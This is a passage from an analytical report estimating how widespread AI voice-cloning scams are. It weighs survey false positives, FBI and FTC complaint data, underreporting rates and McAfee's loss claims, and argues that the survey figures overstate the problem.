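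They also conflict with an experiment cited in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), in which participants correctly recognized the clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. A professor's voice is presumably less familiar than a friend's, and the cloning tools may have differed. The same review puts accuracy across studies mostly between 60 and 80%.

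Practice doesn't seem to make people much better at recognizing AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted 73% of the fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at telling AI voices from real ones. Awareness campaigns may therefore make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

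### What false positives do to a survey

A short formula shows how these errors affect a survey result:

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The detection rate is the share of people targeted by a voice clone who say they were. The false-positive rate is the share of people never targeted who say they were, through carelessness or an honest mistake.

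Suppose that scammers targeted 2% of adults with a cloned voice in the past year, and a survey asks adults whether this happened to them. If 80% of those targeted recognized the voice as cloned and say yes, they add 1.6 percentage points (0.02 × 0.80) to the result. If 10% of everyone else wrongly says yes, they add 9.8 points (0.98 × 0.10). The survey would report 11.4%, nearly six times the true share, and about 86% of those who said yes would be mistaken or not answering seriously.

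With the same 2% truly targeted, a survey result of 25% would require a false-positive rate of about 24%, since (0.25 − 0.016) / 0.98 = 0.239. The table gives the survey result for other combinations of true rate and false-positive rate, with detection held at 80%.

| True share targeted | No false positives | 5% false positives | 10% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 11.4% | 25.1% |
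| 10% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 29.6% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 35.2% |

Two ordinary kinds of error could together produce a false-positive rate of 24%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 68% of Americans get scam calls at least once a week. Someone who gets one a week and mistakes one in 280 for a voice clone has a 17% chance of making that mistake at least once in a year. If 8% of a sample gives bogus answers, in line with Pew's trap questions, and 17% of the rest make an honest mistake, the total is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.17, or about 24%. Both inputs are guesses, and a carefully screened survey would have fewer bogus answers.

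The table also allows a very different reading of the commissioned surveys. If the false-positive rate were 10%, a result of 25% would mean that scammers had targeted about 21% of adults. Readers cannot tell from such a survey alone which reading is right. The best reason to favour the lower one is that AP-NORC's figure for impersonated friends and relatives was only 14%, even though it covered several years and any channel.

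Surveys also miss real cases. A good clone can pass unnoticed, and a victim who later discovers the scam may assume that an actor did the voice. But when the scam is rare, these missed cases change the result very little. In the example with 2% targeted and 10% false positives, the survey would report 11.4% if 80% of targets recognized the clone and 9.8% if none did. At the 80% detection rate, the two kinds of error cancel out if one in 245 untargeted people wrongly says yes, and the survey overstates the problem if more do.

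Missed clones affect an estimate more when there are few false positives, which could be the case for Gallup's finding that 12% of scams involved AI. If victims recognized AI only 37% of the time, as the listeners who knew the professor did, and never suspected it wrongly, the true share would be about 32%, and about 1.9% of adults would have lost money to a scam involving some kind of AI in 2025. Even if every scam that year had used AI, the figure would be no higher than 5.8%, the share of adults who lost money to any scam.

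## Complaints and losses recorded by official bodies

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, labelling 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) "AI Related". Those complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Most of that money was lost to investment fraud, and the FBI doesn't publish a separate count of complaints about cloned voices.

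### What the FBI counts as AI-related

A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count depends on what people wrote, which may differ from what the scammers did. It would presumably include someone who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading bot" that was only an ordinary website, but it would miss a grandmother who paid a scammer using a convincing clone of her grandson's voice and never suspected AI.

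The table shows the crime types most likely to involve a cloned voice. In "business email compromise", a scammer poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Possible use of a voice clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | Fake celebrity endorsement |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | Fake kidnapping |
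| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | Relative in trouble |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | Fake official |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | "Boss" who orders a payment |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, averaging about $145,000 per complaint. The FBI notes that investment losses of all kinds exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. The figures don't show whether that is true, because they would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI.

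The other four rows add up to $59 million. Even if all of that involved cloned voices, which is very unlikely, it would be under 0.3% of the losses reported to the FBI.

These figures are somewhat too low because the breakdown by crime type is incomplete. The AI-related complaints in it add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 short of the total, and the losses fall $95 million short. The FBI's main table also gives crime types for only about 768,000 of the million complaints, so many complaints probably have no crime type. If the missing AI complaints were distributed like the others, there would be about 1,040 confidence and romance complaints instead of 626.

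People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. If family-emergency scams made up much of the AI total, the older group's share should be larger. Older victims may also be less likely to suspect AI or to mention it.

None of these figures can show a trend. The FBI notes in its three-year tables for people aged 60 and over that it did not collect data on AI in 2023 or 2024.

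### What the $5 million covers

The FBI counts family-emergency scams, which it calls distress scams, in its confidence and romance category. Its report puts that category's losses "with a likely AI-nexus" at $19 million. It then says that distress scams use voice cloning and caused over $5 million in losses, but not whether this figure is also limited to cases with a likely AI link. The $5 million could therefore cover every distress scam or only those in which someone mentioned AI.

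Earlier figures favour the second reading, that the $5 million for 2025 covers all distress scams. For 2023, the National Cybersecurity Alliance gives around 200 grandparent scams, with losses of almost $2 million. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 357 "Emergency Scams", whether or not they involved AI, with losses of $2.7 million. A total of $5 million in 2025 would continue that rise.

The number of complaints also suggests that the $5 million covers all distress scams, and that cloned-voice calls are an unknown part of it. At the 2024 average loss of about $7,600, it would take some 660 complaints to reach $5 million. That is more than the 626 AI-related complaints listed for the whole category, which must also include romance scams. This isn't conclusive, because the average may have risen and the 626 is incomplete.

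News coverage of the figure left out the uncertainty. In *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions*, Wooddell reported for a Florida television station that Americans lost more than $5 million in 2025 to "AI voice cloning scams". The story credits the figure to research by the security company Trend Micro, but the FBI is very likely the original source, since the amount, year and type of scam all match its figure.

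According to the same story, survey respondents who lost money to AI-powered scam calls lost an average of more than $18,000. At that average, $5 million in losses would mean fewer than 280 victims in the United States. Either very few victims report these scams to the FBI, or the survey's average is far from typical, or both.

### Impersonated relatives in FTC data

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud, according to the FTC (2026). The agency received more than 1 million reports of imposter scams. About four in five people who filed them had lost no money, Quartz (2026) reported, so the count includes many failed attempts.

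The FTC was warning the public about cloned voices by April 2023 (Underwood, 2023, *FTC Warns Consumers About Voice Cloning AI Scams*), but its published statistics have no category for voice-cloning scams. The *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) sorts reports into 29 main categories, none of which is about AI. It divides imposter scams by whether the scammer posed as a business, a government agency, a romantic interest, tech support, or a relative or friend. People can mention AI when they describe what happened, but the tables don't show how many did.

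The closest available count is therefore impersonation of family and friends by any method.

| Year | Family and friend imposters | All imposter scams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37,340 | 761,775 | 4.9% |
| 2023 | 33,759 | 856,248 | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 34,377 | 845,806 | 4.1% |

The FTC's announcements about 2025 give separate losses for business and government impersonators but no figure for relatives and friends.

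Reports of impersonated relatives and friends fell by 8% between 2022 and 2024, while voice cloning was becoming cheap and easy. This is some evidence against a large increase in cloned-voice calls, but it isn't strong, because the counts combine all channels and a fall in "Hi Mom" texts could offset a rise in phone calls.

Phone calls made up about one in seven reports in 2022. ForkLog's *Scammers Use AI to Imitate the Voices of Victims' Relatives*, which relays a Washington Post story, gives just over 5,100 reports by phone out of more than 36,000, with losses of over $11 million. The phone reports include callers who used no AI. The annual tables don't separate out phone calls for this group, so they don't show whether that share has changed since.

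Losses among older people also appear modest. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024-2025* (2025) ranks the ten frauds that cost people aged 60 and over the most in 2024. Job scams come tenth, at $33 million, and family and friend imposters aren't on the list, so older people's reported losses to these imposters must have been less than that. This limit covers scams through any channel, with or without AI. Some reports give no age, so the full sum could be somewhat higher.

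In 2024 the FTC received 34,377 reports of scammers impersonating relatives and friends, about 96 times the 357 emergency scams the FBI recorded. Part of the gap arises because the FTC category is broader and includes texts and failed attempts. But many people who report these scams evidently never contact the FBI, so the $5 million in losses it recorded is a low starting point for any estimate.

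### Britain, and measurements from calls

Britain doesn't seem to have even a rough official count. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, records cases in which customers were tricked into sending money and groups them by the story the criminal told, such as a fake investment or a call from a supposed bank. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a random sample of people about fraud, whether or not they reported it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, also asks about fraud in its Financial Lives survey. None of the three appears to publish a separate figure for voice cloning that could be compared with Starling's 15 million.

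All of these sources, like the American ones, depend on what victims noticed. Using software to analyse the audio of a random sample of real calls would avoid that problem, but no official body is known to have published such a measurement.

False positives would be as much of a problem here as in surveys. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice and the software wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary calls, then in a million calls it would flag at most 100 real clones and about 10,000 ordinary calls.

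### How much goes unreported

In the Gallup survey, victims or their households had reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. AP-NORC's figure for federal law enforcement alone was 15%. Victims were much more likely to tell a bank (55%). Of those who told nobody, 58% said not knowing where to report was a factor.

Victims are more likely to report larger losses to the authorities. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams that cost them less than $125, 11% of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Because large scams account for most of the money lost, the share of dollars reported should be higher than 13%.

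This fits Gallup's estimate of about $68 billion in total losses for 2025, which would mean that the $16 billion reported to the FTC was 24% of the money lost. The estimate leaves out second scams in the same year, which would raise the total. But the average loss was $5,578 and the median only $500, so a few very large losses have a big effect on the estimate, and a different sample could have produced a noticeably different one.

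The FTC's own adjustment uses much lower reporting rates. They come from a study by Devesh Raval, one of its economists, who took the names of affected consumers from nine FTC cases and checked how many had filed a report. The rate averaged 2.0% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. The FTC then divided the losses reported in 2024 by these rates:

- Losses under $1,000 came to $154 million. Dividing by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion.
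- Losses of $1,000 or more came to $12.6 billion. Dividing by 0.067 gives about $188 billion.

The total, before rounding, was $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the money reported. The FTC therefore made a second, more cautious estimate, which assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report. That gave $31.3 billion, less than a sixth of the first estimate.

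Gallup's figure of $68 billion is between the two, although it is for the following year. Gallup also found higher reporting rates than Raval did, perhaps because it interviewed people who knew they had been scammed, whereas some of the consumers in the FTC's cases may never have realized it.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) also scaled up the FBI's figures, including those for AI, to estimate total losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the total was $148.2 billion and that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the Federation seems to have used one multiplier for everything. The $6.3 billion should then be part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI's AI label applies to complaints already in its total. Using one multiplier also assumes that victims of AI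 fraud report at the same rate as other victims.

### Recorded losses compared with McAfee's

McAfee's survey answers imply that Americans had lost more than $9 billion to AI voice scams by April 2023. The table shows what total losses would be at different reporting rates, based on the $5 million recorded by the FBI.

| Share of losses reported | Basis | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Gallup, scams of $2,000 or more | $25 million |
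| 13% | Gallup, all scams | $38 million |
| 6.7% | FTC, larger losses | $75 million |
| 2% | FTC, smaller losses | $250 million |
| 1% | Assumed | $500 million |
| 0.06% | Needed to match McAfee | $9 billion |

For officially recorded losses to match McAfee's figures, victims would have to report only one dollar of every 1,800 lost. The reporting rates in the Gallup and FTC research are much higher, though neither organization measured the rate for voice-cloning scams specifically.

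One weakness of the comparison is that the $5 million covers a single year, while McAfee's question had no time limit. But even if losses had stayed at the 2025 level for five years and victims had reported one dollar in every hundred, the total would be only $2.5 billion.

Some of McAfee's respondents may also have meant calls from a fake official or kidnapper. Adding the FBI's AI-related losses for extortion, government impersonation and the whole confidence and romance category raises the starting figure to $29 million. At a reporting rate of 1%, actual losses would be $2.9 billion, about a third of McAfee's implied total. This estimate is generous, since much of the $29 million probably involved chatbots or fake pictures.

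Victims who never suspect AI account for little of the difference, because they would not have told McAfee about a clone either. If the $5 million covers all distress scams, it already includes their losses.

The FTC's figures for 2022, the last full year before McAfee's survey, provide a check that avoids most of these problems. They count phone calls from fake relatives and friends, whether or not anyone suspected AI. Victims reported losing about $11 million. If that was only 2% of the real losses, the total would be $550 million, and McAfee's implied $9 billion would still be 16 times as large.

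Gallup's survey provides another check that doesn't rely on complaints. If the 12% of scams that victims linked to AI cost as much on average as the rest, they account for about $8 billion of the $68 billion. That covers every use of AI, in a year when the technology was much better and more widespread than in early 2023. If investment fraud made up 71% of that amount, as it did of the FBI's AI-related losses, about $2.4 billion would remain for all other AI scams, including voice clones.
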